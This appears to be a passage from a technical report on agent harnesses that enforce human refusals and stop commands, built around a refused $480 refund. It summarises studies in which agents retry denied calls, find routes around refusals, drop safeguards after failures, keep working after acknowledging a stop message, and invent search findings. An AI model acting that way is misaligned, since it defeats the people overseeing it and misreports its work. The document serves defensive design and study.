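SET state = 'refused',
    decided_by = 'refunds-manager',
    reason = 'Customer has not returned the goods'
WHERE action_id = '7f3c' AND state IN ('pending', 'approved');
```

An approval uses a similar statement that applies only if the state is still "pending", so it can't replace a refusal. A refusal can replace an approval that the harness hasn't acted on yet. If the manager and her colleague answer at the same moment, and one approves while the other refuses, the refund ends up refused whichever answer arrives first. The transaction that marks the refund as in flight changes "approved" to "sent". If the manager refuses after that, the refusal statement changes no row, and the harness has to tell her that it has already sent the call.

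One turn may need several decisions, and Convex can save them in a single operation that stores either all of them or none. If the manager refuses both the refund and the email, a crash can't leave the refund refused and the email still waiting for approval.

Step 3 also prevents retry policies from acting on the refusal. In Temporal, the activity can return "refused" as its result instead of raising an error, so Temporal has no failure to retry. In Genkit, the application can use `respond`, which supplies the tool's result without running the tool again. The result type in Genkit's transfer example contains only a confirmation number, so a developer would first have to add a field for refusals.

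Some toolkits distinguish a denied call from a failed one. Convex has a separate state for each. In AI SDK, a TypeScript toolkit for building agents, the *tool approvals* documentation describes rules that can record an automatic denial with a reason and return a denied result. AgentScope, another agent toolkit, instead turns a denied call into an error result, after which the model "may retry with a different approach".

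The order in step 4 matters because permissions tend to last. AgentScope saves any "allow" rule that a reviewer accepts, and later calls that match it run without asking. Suppose the manager accepted such a rule last month for refunds up to $500. If the harness read that rule first, it would pay the $480 refund she has just refused. Joshi recommends deciding refusals before every other check and letting no later check override them. This is harder than it sounds, and even Joshi's own harness does not decide refusals first.

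The harness also has to recognise the refused refund if the model proposes it in another form. An approval should match one exact call, but a refusal that did the same would miss a refund of $479, or five refunds of $96. Joshi's harness similarly reads shell commands strictly when deciding whether to approve them, and loosely when looking for a reason to refuse. The harness can block every refund on order 4417 until someone lifts the refusal. This will sometimes block a legitimate refund, such as one for a second item, which a person then has to review.

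### What the model should be told

Mastra's default text for a declined call is "Tool call was not approved by the user". It doesn't give a reason, and a model could take it to mean that the user hasn't answered yet. A reviewer can supply a reason. Mastra passes it to the model in place of the tool's result and stores it with the call, so it remains when the application reloads the conversation.

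Joshi recommends that every refusal text name its source, such as a person, a rule or a safety check, and state that the action was not performed. If a firm rule caused the refusal, the text should also forbid workarounds. The results for three of the weekend refund's possible endings could read:

| What happened | Result for the model |
|---|---|
| The manager refused | "Not performed. The refunds manager refused this refund because the customer has not returned the goods. Do not propose it again in another form. Do not tell the customer that a refund is coming." |
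| The request expired | "Not performed. Nobody answered the approval request, and nobody refused it. You may ask once more during working hours." |
| The payment service didn't answer | "Outcome unknown. The refund may have gone through. Do not propose it again." |

Using "denied" for all three would mislead the model about the last two. Joshi warns of one such error, in which an operator's stop closes an approval request and the model receives "denied, do not retry", although nobody refused anything.

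A detailed reason can also show the model how to avoid a rule. "Refunds above $100 need approval" may lead the model to issue five smaller refunds. "The customer has not returned the goods" instead points to a real-world condition that would have to change. The reviewer's record can contain the full rule even if the model's copy doesn't.

The text can't enforce the refusal. Joshi leaves open whether models retry a refused action by writing it differently, and the next section covers measurements of what they do. So the harness can also end the turn after several refusals. This stops an agent that keeps proposing the same refund, but it may also stop one that was about to try an acceptable alternative, such as asking the customer to return the goods. Joshi's harness has such a limit, but Joshi chose the number without evidence.

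The system could count the refund agent's repeated proposals of the refused refund separately from other refusals. Two attempts at the same refund after a clear "no" are a better reason to call a person than two unrelated refusals. The count has to survive restarts, like the run's other limits.

### Why repeating a check weakens it

Suppose a checker reviews calls automatically and wrongly allows a bad one with probability *p*. If each try is independent of the others, the checker correctly refuses once with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the bad call gets through at least once in *n* tries is therefore

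1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Tries | Checker wrong 1% of the time | Checker wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 42 | 34% | 88% |

The last row covers one hour of Temporal's default retries, including the first attempt. A single wrong approval pays the refund, even if the checker correctly refused every earlier attempt. Keeping the total risk to 5% over ten tries would require an error rate of only about 0.5% per try.

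The formula doesn't apply to a rule that always returns the same result for the same call. If such a rule wrongly allows 5% of bad calls, those calls pass on the first try and the other 95% never pass, so repeating the check doesn't change the risk.

A language model used as a checker may fall in between. Suppose it always refuses 90 of 100 bad calls and allows each of the other ten half the time. Its error rate on a single try is still 5%, but after ten tries almost all of the ten ambiguous calls have passed, so about 10% of the bad calls get through instead of 40%. A developer can find out which pattern applies by sending the same refused calls to the checker many times.

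Tries can also depend on each other in a way that raises the risk. An agent that rewords the call after each refusal may learn what the checker objects to, so later tries are more likely to pass than the first. If the chance of wrongly passing rose from 5% to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% over five tries, the chance of at least one wrongly passing would be 56%, compared with 23% at a constant 5%.

A tired reviewer could produce the same rising pattern. By the fifth request for the same refund, the manager may click "approve" to stop the requests, or because they assume something has changed. The catalogue of harness decisions has only thin evidence for this. Joshi notes having once seen harmless approval requests push people toward a mode that asks less often. Still, the calculation shows that even a small increase in mistakes per request matters when requests are repeated.

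### When a new request is legitimate

A final refusal can permanently block a good call. The manager may have looked at the wrong order, or a checker may have objected to a harmless call. Retrying would correct some of these mistakes. If a checker wrongly refuses 10% of good calls, independently each time, it refuses the same good call twice in a row only 1% of the time. But retrying also gives every bad call another chance to be approved.

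If the checker is unreliable, the harness can instead run the check three times and follow the majority, with the number of checks fixed before the first answer. If the checks are independent, the share of bad calls allowed falls from 5% to 0.7%, and the share of good calls refused falls from 10% to 2.8%. Repeating the check up to three times until it approves the call would reduce wrong refusals further, to 0.1%, but would allow 14% of bad calls.

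A permission check that returns no answer, perhaps because the service is down, is not a refusal, so the harness can repeat the check until it gets a decision. An expired login isn't a refusal either. When a model provider rejects its credentials, Joshi's harness renews the login once and then stops, since a second rejection probably means the fault isn't temporary. Decline codes for card payments, covered in a later section, serve a similar purpose.

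Once someone has refused, a new request needs new facts or new authority:

| What has changed since the refusal | May the agent ask again? |
|---|---|
| The warehouse records that the parcel has arrived | Yes. The manager's reason no longer holds |
| The manager realises that she looked at the wrong order | Yes. She can invite a new request |
| A director who may overrule the manager takes over the case | Yes, with the refusal in view |
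| The model writes a more persuasive explanation | No |
| The limit for automatic refunds rises to $500 | No. The customer still has the goods |
| Another manager of the same rank comes on shift | No. She would be a second try at the same check |
| The server restarts | No |

The new facts have to come from a system that the model can't write to. The model's explanation could include a false report that the parcel has arrived, and Joshi lists calls containing false claims of prior approval among the cases a harness must handle. The harness should read the warehouse record itself and allow one new request for each relevant change.

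The new request gets its own action identifier, and the reviewer sees the earlier refusal next to what has changed: "You refused this $480 refund on Monday because the customer had not returned the goods. The warehouse recorded the parcel on Tuesday at 14:20." If she approves it, that covers only the new call. The old entry stays "refused", so a worker that resumes Monday's run still can't send the original refund.

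Showing a reviewer the earlier refusal may make her more likely to refuse again, even when the first decision was a mistake. Hiding the refusal would be worse, because she couldn't tell a corrected request from a repeated one. Links in the request to the order and the warehouse record can reduce the bias by letting her check the facts herself.

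## What models do after a refusal or a stop

On Monday, the harness stores the manager's refusal and adds a result to the transcript that reads "Not performed" and gives her reason. The conversation then goes back to the model, which can respond in four ways. It can stop and tell the user that the manager refused the refund, or ask a question, such as whether the customer has sent the parcel back. It can also propose the same refund again, or try to achieve the same effect another way, such as by issuing $480 of store credit.

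A harness that checks stored refusals will catch the second refund proposal, but it may miss the store credit, which is a call to a different tool. The studies in this section test refusals by rules, failed safety checks, stop messages and search tools that report no results, but none of them counts all four responses after a person says no.

### Repeating the call, or asking first

*LEANGUARD* gives the most direct figures on repeated calls. The study placed a rule checker between five Qwen models and the simulated tools of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Each model worked through 278 tasks with each of two kinds of denial. A bare denial stated only that the call had not run. An explained denial identified the broken rule and included a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

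| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Blocked calls, bare denial | Blocked calls, explained denial | Recovered actions, bare → explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (0.8) | 426 for 307 actions | 383 for 276 actions | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3.5 (2) | 271 for 141 | 144 for 104 | 8 → 13 |
| Qwen3.5 (4) | 91 for 56 | 62 for 42 | 9 → 12 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 88 for 57 | 57 for 46 | 9 → 8 |
| Qwen3.8 (27) | 107 for 59 | 73 for 58 | 3 → 10 |
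| All five | 983 for 620 | 719 for 526 | 34 → 48 |

The two-billion-parameter model tried each denied action nearly twice on average after bare denials, and about 1.4 times when the denials included explanations. Across all five models, repeat attempts fell from 363 with bare denials to 193 with explanations. The smallest model made about 1.4 attempts per action under both kinds of denial.

The last column counts recovered actions, in which the agent met the missing requirement, issued the call again and got it past the checker. For example, an agent tries to exchange an item without the customer's agreement, and the checker blocks the call. The agent then asks the customer, who agrees, and the same exchange goes through. The second attempt is legitimate because the facts have changed since the first.

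Agents recovered 9.1% of denied actions when the denial included an explanation and 5.5% when it didn't. The rest never ran, and many were rightly blocked. Across both kinds of denial, 268 blocked calls concerned something the customer didn't own, and 313 broke a rule that no confirmation could satisfy.

Of these studies, this one also comes closest to measuring whether agents ask, but the measure is imprecise. It counts some agents that recovered an action by looking up a record instead of asking anyone, and it leaves out agents that asked the customer and got a "no". A separate model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

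Some denied calls needed a correction rather than a confirmation. After the runs, the researchers used a program to search for small edits that would have made a denied call acceptable. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by an argument, and 64 of those edits changed a refund's destination to the order's original payment method. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had already made the same correction, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. A harness that blocked every later refund on an order after any denial would have stopped those corrections. The broad block on order 4417 is appropriate because the manager objected to the refund itself, not to where the money was going.

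All of these results come from one family of models, with simulated customers and one run per task under each kind of denial. Explanations also made no clear difference to the task success rate, which was 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explained ones.

### Finding another route

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give agents. One had been debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask before acting. After the practitioner had refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner believed it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected them.

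This is one person's recollection, and it may describe acceptable behaviour. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent continuing after a refusal may have found a permitted way to do the job. Their follow-up survey of 115 practitioners didn't measure how common such experiences are, because the team dropped its question on unexpected behaviour after a trial run.

Users often want an agent to look for alternatives after a refusal. If a developer won't let it install a package, writing the few missing lines of code may be the ideal response. But an alternative can also defeat the purpose of the refusal. Salerno and colleagues give the example of refusing access to a file of passwords, which could mean "don't read this file" or "don't do anything that needs my password".

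The refund refusal is ambiguous in the same way. Store credit would solve the problem if the manager refused because the customer's card had expired, but it would give away the same $480 if she refused because the customer still has the goods. The harness has the same call and the same "no" in both cases, and only her reason distinguishes them.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents drop a safeguard on the way to finishing a task. The researchers gave seven models 12 kinds of task that involved changing files, uploading documents or querying databases. Each task required a protective step first, such as making a backup, scanning a document or validating access. In some runs the service behind that step failed, and the researchers examined the files, uploads and queries directly to see what the agent did next.

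Agents went on to act without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%) when the faults targeted the protective services, and in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) when the faults fell at random. The random rate was lower partly because those agents met fewer failures of a protective service. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still completed the task, so a team that measured only task completion would have counted those runs as successes.

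Agents acted without a safeguard in 84 of 251 runs (33.5%) in which nothing had failed, so failures were not the main reason for missing safeguards. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a failure, but it had skipped the safeguard from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept every safeguard in all 36 of its runs.

In a second experiment with four models, Ma and colleagues varied how the failed service reported its status. Agents dropped the safeguard in 43 of 143 runs when the result reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete step and 48 of 142 when it reported an unknown status. In 68 runs, an agent checked a signed statement that the protection was not in place and still planned the unprotected action. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the safeguard more often after repeated failures, in 7 of 36 runs after one planned failure, 16 after two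 and 20 after three. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

The experiment shows that an agent can have accurate information about a missing safeguard in its transcript and still go ahead. But these percentages can't be used to estimate how agents respond to a person's refusal. An out-of-order scanner isn't an objection to the upload, and an agent may reasonably assume that its user still wants it. A model could be more likely to stop after an explicit "no" from the manager.

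### Stopping in the middle of a task

An operator who sends a stop message to a running agent relies on the model to notice and obey it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested noticing and obeying separately. Agents had to check a server's health by running several harmless commands and then write a summary. After the first or second command, a message told them to stop, run nothing further and report back. It appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

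| Model | Where the stop message appeared | Agents that mentioned it | Agents that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, later test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, later test | Command output | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

An agent can have a good reason to ignore an instruction in a command's output, because a malicious server could use such messages to manipulate it, as Munirathinam acknowledges. That doesn't explain the second row, in which the two OpenAI models acknowledged the message every time but still ran about two and a half more commands on average and finished the job. The extra commands do no harm in a health check, but the refund agent could use two more calls to send the payment and the email.

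When the server sent a request to stay away before the models had started, four of the models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials (82.5%). A model's response at the start didn't predict its response mid-task. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials at the start but never stopped mid-task, while Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew in 11 of 20 at the start and stopped in 16 of 20 mid-task. An operator relying on cooperation therefore has to test the same model at both points.

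A model can also go ahead despite a request to stay away if its instructions give permission elsewhere. GPT-4o went ahead with the check in four of five trials when the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the conversation) stated that the server's owner had authorized it. An old approval left in a transcript might similarly lead a model to continue despite a later stop.

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and none are from the GPT-6 or Claude 5.5 generations. The study's newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, appears only in a final test with simulated tools, where it stopped on request in at most 5 of 20 trials. Newer models may do better, but the results give no basis for assuming so.

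*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for interruptions. The study tested 12 models on 16 types of unsafe behaviour, with 67 simulated scenarios for each type. Failing to respond properly to an interruption and resisting or delaying a correction were among the types with lower failure rates. The average failure rate across all types was 47.1%, and the highest was 77.9%, for acting on misleading information. The paper suggests that models cope better when a boundary is clear and something explicit triggers it, as with an interruption.

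A below-average rate can still be high for an agent that makes payments. The scenarios ended after at most four turns, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent would still respect a stop an hour later. Two of the worst results were for agents that became unstable over a long task (71.5%) or drifted away from its objective (67.7%). One model, GPT-5.4, expanded the scenarios, played the user who pressured the agent and served as the main judge, although three other models mostly agreed with its verdicts.

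### Carrying on under a changed instruction

Sometimes a person interrupts an agent to change the task, as when the manager reduces the refund from $480 to $400. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in *When Users Change Their Mind*, using 165 web tasks, including shopping, map searches and managing code. They ran each task from a request that was incomplete, wrong or too detailed. They then replayed the first 60% of that run and added a user message that supplied a missing requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail.

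Models did most of their adapting within about ten actions of the message, after which their success rates levelled off. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request in about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 44% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38%, while the other three models ended between 23% and 30%.

Agents that never received the correction to a mistake almost never met the final request, so most of the successes with corrected mistakes came from acting on the correction. Being told about the change made less difference for withdrawn details, because an agent that kept following the original request often reached the right result anyway. Withdrawing a detail also loosens the task, while a refusal restricts it, so corrected mistakes are the closer comparison for the manager's change.

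Opus failed 45% of the tasks, but some of those were probably too hard for it regardless of whether it could adapt to the interruption. Zou and colleagues' results can't separate the two causes, because they compared interrupted agents with agents that never got the new information, not with agents that had the full request from the start.

In tasks with an added requirement where both the interrupted agent and its comparison run failed, most models took more actions and produced more text after the message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed four tasks only when it received the message, and it took about 22 extra actions on each. If the refund agent hasn't settled on the $400 refund within a few steps of the manager's change, extra steps are unlikely to help, so the harness should pause the agent and ask the manager to look.

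### What wording can change

The wording of a refusal is easy to change, and its effect depends on the model. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) stripped a search index of the Wikipedia articles that could answer a set of questions. An ordinary search tool would have returned irrelevant passages, but their tool could report that it had found no reliable results. The researchers counted how often each agent then answered "unknown".

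| Agents | Ordinary search | Instruction in the system prompt | Search tool that refuses and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

For the first three agents, the refusal also cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory instead. They were right without any supporting passage in 39% of cases, and wrong or evasive in about 43%. A standing instruction to answer "unknown" without evidence had more effect on them, but they followed it in only about one case in six.

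This evidence is indirect because the search tool didn't prohibit anything. Answering from memory is a legitimate alternative, and a correct answer would have satisfied a user who wanted a best guess, but not one who needed a source. The more capable models were no more likely to defer to the tool, so a developer can't count on a newer model to accept a refusal as final.

An explicit direction in the tool result can help. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "unknown" in 57% of cases when the tool returned a message that it had found nothing, and in 81% when the message also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown". A mild warning above the usual irrelevant passages had almost no effect. The refusal text for the refund should therefore also list what the model may do next, and the system prompt should contain the general rule.

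General reminders also help in most cases. Jia and colleagues ran every scenario once with a prompt that told the agent it was trusted to work independently, and once with a prompt that stressed its limits and the risks of its actions. The second prompt reduced unsafe behaviour for most models and most types of risk, but helped least with misleading information and long tasks.

A model can also give a false account of what happened. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, almost never answered "unknown" after a refusal. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. A refund agent that did this could tell the customer the money was on its way. The harness should take the refund's status from the action record, not from the model's summary.

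### What the harness has to enforce

A reviewer who refuses a tool call may be objecting to that call alone or to the result it would produce. Her screen can have one button for "not this way" and another for "not at all". After the first, the agent may look for alternatives, and each one goes through the normal checks. After the second, the harness blocks every tool that could produce the result. If she doesn't choose, the wider block is the safer default for payments, because wrongly blocking a store credit causes a delay, while wrongly issuing one costs $480.

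Ma and colleagues built a safeguard called ARGUS on a similar principle. It attaches each requirement to the effect instead of to a particular tool or sequence of steps. For an upload, it works as follows:

1. Trusted rules outside the model's control state what must be true before any document leaves, such as a successful scan and a valid authorization.
2. ARGUS records evidence for each requirement and ties it to the exact contents and destination. If the document changes after the scan, the evidence no longer counts.
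3. If a step fails, the agent may propose another plan. ARGUS tries the plan on a copy of the files and rejects it if any action would lack its protection.
4. Just before the real upload, ARGUS checks the requirements again, whichever tool the agent is using.

The researchers tested ARGUS in 864 runs with four models. All 97 losses of protection happened in runs without ARGUS, and none in the 576 runs scheduled with it, which is expected if every relevant action has to pass through the check.

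Blocking alone left some permitted work unfinished. When the protective services failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also gave guidance on acceptable ways to continue. With guidance, DeepSeek Flash rose from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. The guidance added no new tools, so the models had not been using options they already had. After the manager's refusal, the harness could list sending the customer a returns label as an action the refund agent may still take.

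In the refund example, the rule would cover any transfer of value to the customer for order 4417, whether as a card refund, store credit or a voucher, until the warehouse records the goods. Somebody has to list the tools that can make such a transfer and update the list when the retailer adds one. ARGUS has the same limit, since it protects only actions its developers have registered.

Enforcing a stop is simpler than relying on the model to obey it. Munirathinam added a program to the agent's loop that checked each tool result for the stop message and ended the loop as soon as it appeared. The program stopped all 120 trials across six models, while the same models stopped on their own in only 28 of 120. None of the 60 trials without a stop message ended early. This design guarantees a stop once the program detects the message, because the model never gets another turn. When an operator sends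 the stop, the harness can end the loop directly without first showing the model a message.

A check on tool calls also misses harm that an agent does through its replies. *LEANGUARD* tested attacks of this kind. In customer service and travel, they succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the checker and 30.2% with it. Even if the harness blocks every payment on order 4417, the agent could promise the customer a refund in a chat reply. The harness should hold replies about that order until it has compared them with the stored refusal.

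## Restart rules in machinery, card payments and securities trading

Factories, card networks and brokers had rules for restarting halted work long before language models could call tools. Many of those rules would suit the refund agent almost unchanged, but most of them assume that whatever restarts will do the same thing as before. A model can instead look for another way to finish the job.

### Releasing an emergency stop

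Suppose a packing machine jams. A worker presses the emergency stop and reaches inside to free a box. A colleague at the other end of the line sees the button pressed in, assumes somebody forgot about it, and releases it. If releasing the button restarted the machine, the machine could crush the first worker's hand.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on machinery, prohibits a machine from restarting when its emergency stop is released. Releasing the stop may only permit a restart, and someone must then start the machine with a deliberate action, whatever caused the stoppage. The stop command stays in force until a person specifically overrides it, and stop controls take priority over start controls.

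ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, has the same rule, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*. IDEC's *Intended resetting* quotes clauses requiring that a person reset the stop intentionally and that the machine's instructions call for an inspection first to find out why somebody used it. Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, reads the standard as allowing a reset only at the button that triggered the stop, and only once the hazard is gone, so a control room couldn't clear every stop in the plant from one screen.

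Before the machine starts, the operator must also be able to check from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, there must be a warning early enough for people to get out or prevent the start.

For the refund agent, clearing an operator's stop should leave all waiting calls on hold. A separate action should resume the run, after the harness has read the stored refusals and checked for calls with unknown outcomes. Whoever clears the stop should first find out the reason for it, and a colleague with another screen open shouldn't be able to clear the manager's stop by accident.

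A server restart is the agent's equivalent of a power cut. Under the machinery regulation, a machine must not start unexpectedly when its power or network connection returns, and it must still stop if someone has already given the command. A harness that kept its stop only in memory would not meet this requirement, because Saturday's restart would erase the stop. The documentation for PLCnext, a range of industrial controllers, describes one restart block for when the controller starts up and another for when someone releases the emergency stop. A harness needs both, because restarting the server or clearing a stop doesn't mean anyone has decided to pay a refund.

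Machines in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention if this creates no hazard. By the same reasoning, the harness could look up order 4417 again after a crash without asking anybody, but it would have to ask before sending the refund.

The rule for remote restarts is stricter. The European Union lets the supervisor of a self-driving machine start it remotely only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through a device, and the machine's protective devices are working. If the manager can resume the refund agent from her phone, the screen should show her the waiting calls and any unsettled ones alongside the resume button.

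The agent differs from the packing machine in two major ways. First, the machine repeats a fixed motion in a known place, so engineers can build a guard around it and a worker can look inside before restarting it. A restarted model can propose $480 of store credit instead of the refund, and inspecting the refund call wouldn't reveal that. Second, cutting the power to a motor ends its motion, but halting the agent doesn't stop a refund request that has already left the harness for the payment service. The regulation requires the stop controls of machines that work together to also stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. A harness can stop its own sub-agents, but it can't control a queue at another company.

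### Card declines that allow another try

When a shop charges a card, the shop's bank sends an authorization request to the bank that issued the card. If the issuing bank declines the payment, it returns a code giving the reason. Visa's *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission* (2020) describes how the network sorted these codes into four categories, which determine whether the shop may try again. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* lists the codes in each category.

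| Visa category | Examples | May the shop try again? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The issuer will never approve | Stolen card, closed account | No |
| 2. The issuer can't approve now | Insufficient funds, issuer's system down | Yes, up to 15 times in 30 days |
| 3. The details are wrong | Expired card, wrong security code | Yes, up to 15 times in 30 days, with new details where needed |
| 4. Everything else | Technical codes with little meaning for the shop | Yes |

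PayPal gives 15 as the limit for the second and third categories, but says fees begin only after 20 retries in 30 days. TD's *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees*, a notice from a Canadian bank, also gives the fee threshold as 20 failed attempts. After a Category 1 decline, the first retry incurs a fee. PayPal lists the fee as 10 cents for a domestic payment and 25 cents for a cross-border one.

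Category 1 also contains codes for customers who have stopped a payment or revoked their permission for it. Withdrawn consent is therefore as final as a stolen card, and the harness should treat the manager's refusal the same way.

Visa has had to correct its categories in both directions. Category 1 originally included four codes that could describe a temporary problem, including one for a card that isn't valid in a particular region. Shops couldn't retry those payments and lost sales, so Visa moved the codes to Category 2 in April 2021. *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026), a notice from Checkout.com, reports that "transaction not permitted to cardholder" will count as "issuer will never approve" from 25 October 2026. A retailer that sorts refusals into permanent and temporary ones will make similar mistakes. When it corrects them, the new rule should apply only to new requests, because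 applying it to old refusals could let a refused refund go through without another review.

Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) lists six decline codes that permanently bar any further request for the same online or telephone payment with the same card number and expiry date. One of these codes is for an expired card. If the customer supplies a new expiry date, the ban no longer covers the request, because the card details have changed.

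For other declines, PayPal reports that Mastercard charges a fee after ten retries in 24 hours or 35 in 30 days. Mastercard also attaches merchant advice codes to some declines, which recommend a next step:

- Code 01 means that the shop should get new account details.
- Code 02 means that it should try again later, and PayPal suggests waiting 72 hours.
- Code 03 means that it should not try again.
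- Code 21 means that the customer has cancelled a recurring payment, so the shop should not resubmit it.
- Codes 24 to 30 are for insufficient funds and give waiting times from one hour to ten days.

The refund harness could store a similar instruction with each refusal, such as "never" or "not before the warehouse records the parcel". Visa allows retries after a vague decline, but the harness should treat a refusal without an instruction as final. A needless retry of a card payment costs the shop a few cents, and the issuer still decides whether to approve it. If an agent retries a refused refund and an unreliable checker lets it through, the retailer loses $480.

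### Changing the request to get around a decline

Card networks also restrict merchants from altering a declined request and retrying it. According to TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards*, some payment systems avoided penalties by retrying with a different amount. Under the updated standards, a decline with advice code 03 or 21 bars the merchant from charging the same card for 30 days, even if the amount changes. Elavon's *Visa System Integrity Manual* (2021) lists other information that a merchant may not manipulate when retrying, including its country, its type of business and how it entered the card details.

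An agent that changes a refused refund from $480 to $479 is doing much the same thing. The card rules still leave a gap. PayPal explains that Visa counts retries by credential, so a shop pays no fee if it first submits a token (a substitute for the card number) and then submits the number itself to charge the same customer.

Card networks can close such gaps one message field at a time, because all card payments use the same kind of message. But a model can produce the same effect with a different tool, such as one that issues store credit, so only blocking the effect itself will stop it.

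### When the issuer's answer is lost

A shop that receives a decline has an answer, even if the only reason given is that the issuer's system was down. If the connection fails before any answer reaches the shop, the issuer may have approved the payment and reserved the customer's money. The shop then has no code to look up, so none of the four categories applies.

In Italy, Mastercard requires the banks of certain shops, including supermarkets and restaurants, to support reversals for prepaid cards when a technical fault prevents the banks from passing on the issuer's response. A reversal is a message that cancels all or part of an earlier approval. In Italy and elsewhere in Europe, a shop or its bank has 24 hours to send a reversal after cancelling an authorized payment. The customer with a prepaid card gets the reserved money back, and the shop can start again from a known position.

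The refund agent can't rely on this method. An authorization only reserves money, so cancelling it is simple, but a completed refund has already moved $480 to the customer.

Visa's rules for original credit transactions, which are payments sent to a card, address a problem closer to the refund's. The sender's bank can ask the recipient's bank to confirm that the money reached the account, and the recipient's bank has five calendar days to respond (Visa, 2024). If the recipient's bank does not confirm this, the sender's bank may submit an adjustment within 30 days of the date Visa processed the payment. Some kinds of account transfer follow separate rules.

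So the sender asks about the first payment before sending another, and may wait days for the answer. The same order is right for Monday's refund, but no one is obliged to answer the retailer. Visa can require both banks to take part in an inquiry, while the operators of most tools that an agent calls have no such duty.

### Resending orders after a broken connection

Investment funds, brokers and exchanges send each other orders through FIX (Financial Information eXchange), a messaging standard that the FIX Trading Community maintains. Each side numbers its messages in sequence, so a missing number means a message was lost. In an invented example, a fund's connection to its broker fails just after 10:00, when the broker has processed everything up to message 101.

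| Number | Message from the fund | What the fund does at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | Buy 1,000 shares for no more than $20 each | Sends it again |
| 103 | Heartbeat, a signal that the connection works | Skips it |
| 104 | Sell 500 shares at the current price | Skips it, because the price has fallen |
| 105 | Login after the break | Skips it |

1. The fund reconnects at 10:20 with a login numbered 105. The broker's system was expecting 102, so it detects the gap and requests every message from 102 onwards.
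2. The fund still wants the first order. It sends the order again as 102, with a flag that marks it as a possible duplicate and the time it was originally sent. If the broker has already processed number 102, its system ignores the copy.
3. The fund no longer wants to sell. It sends a "gap fill" message numbered 103, which sets the next expected number to 106. This skips the heartbeat, the old sell order and the login together.
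4. The fund's next new message is 106.

FIX has a separate flag for an order that may repeat an earlier one under a new message number. Suppose the fund sends another purchase as message 106 and gets no acknowledgement, though no message numbers are missing. The fund can send the purchase again as 107, marked as a possible resend, with the same order identifier. Because 107 is a new number, the broker can't detect the repeat by checking message numbers. Its order system has to look up the order identifier, which serves as an idempotency key.

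When a broker rejects an order, it sends a numbered message with the order's identifier and the status "rejected". If the connection breaks before the message arrives, the fund later finds a gap in the broker's message numbers and requests the missing messages. It then receives the original rejection, so it doesn't need to resubmit the order to find out what happened. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed a similar feature.

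The refund harness can do what the fund did at 10:20. When it resumes on Monday, it should decide whether anyone still wants each saved call, and record the calls it drops. Skipping a message doesn't undo an action already taken on it. If the broker had carried out the sale and then lost its record of message 104, the gap fill wouldn't have reversed the trade. The harness should therefore drop only calls it knows it never dispatched.

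FIX works because both sides number and store their messages, which few of the services that agents use will do. It also depends on the fund's software resending the order it stored. A model that wrote the sell order again from scratch might propose two sales of 250 shares with new identifiers, and neither flag would mark them as repeats.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

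A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A retailer's refund agent probably falls into neither group.

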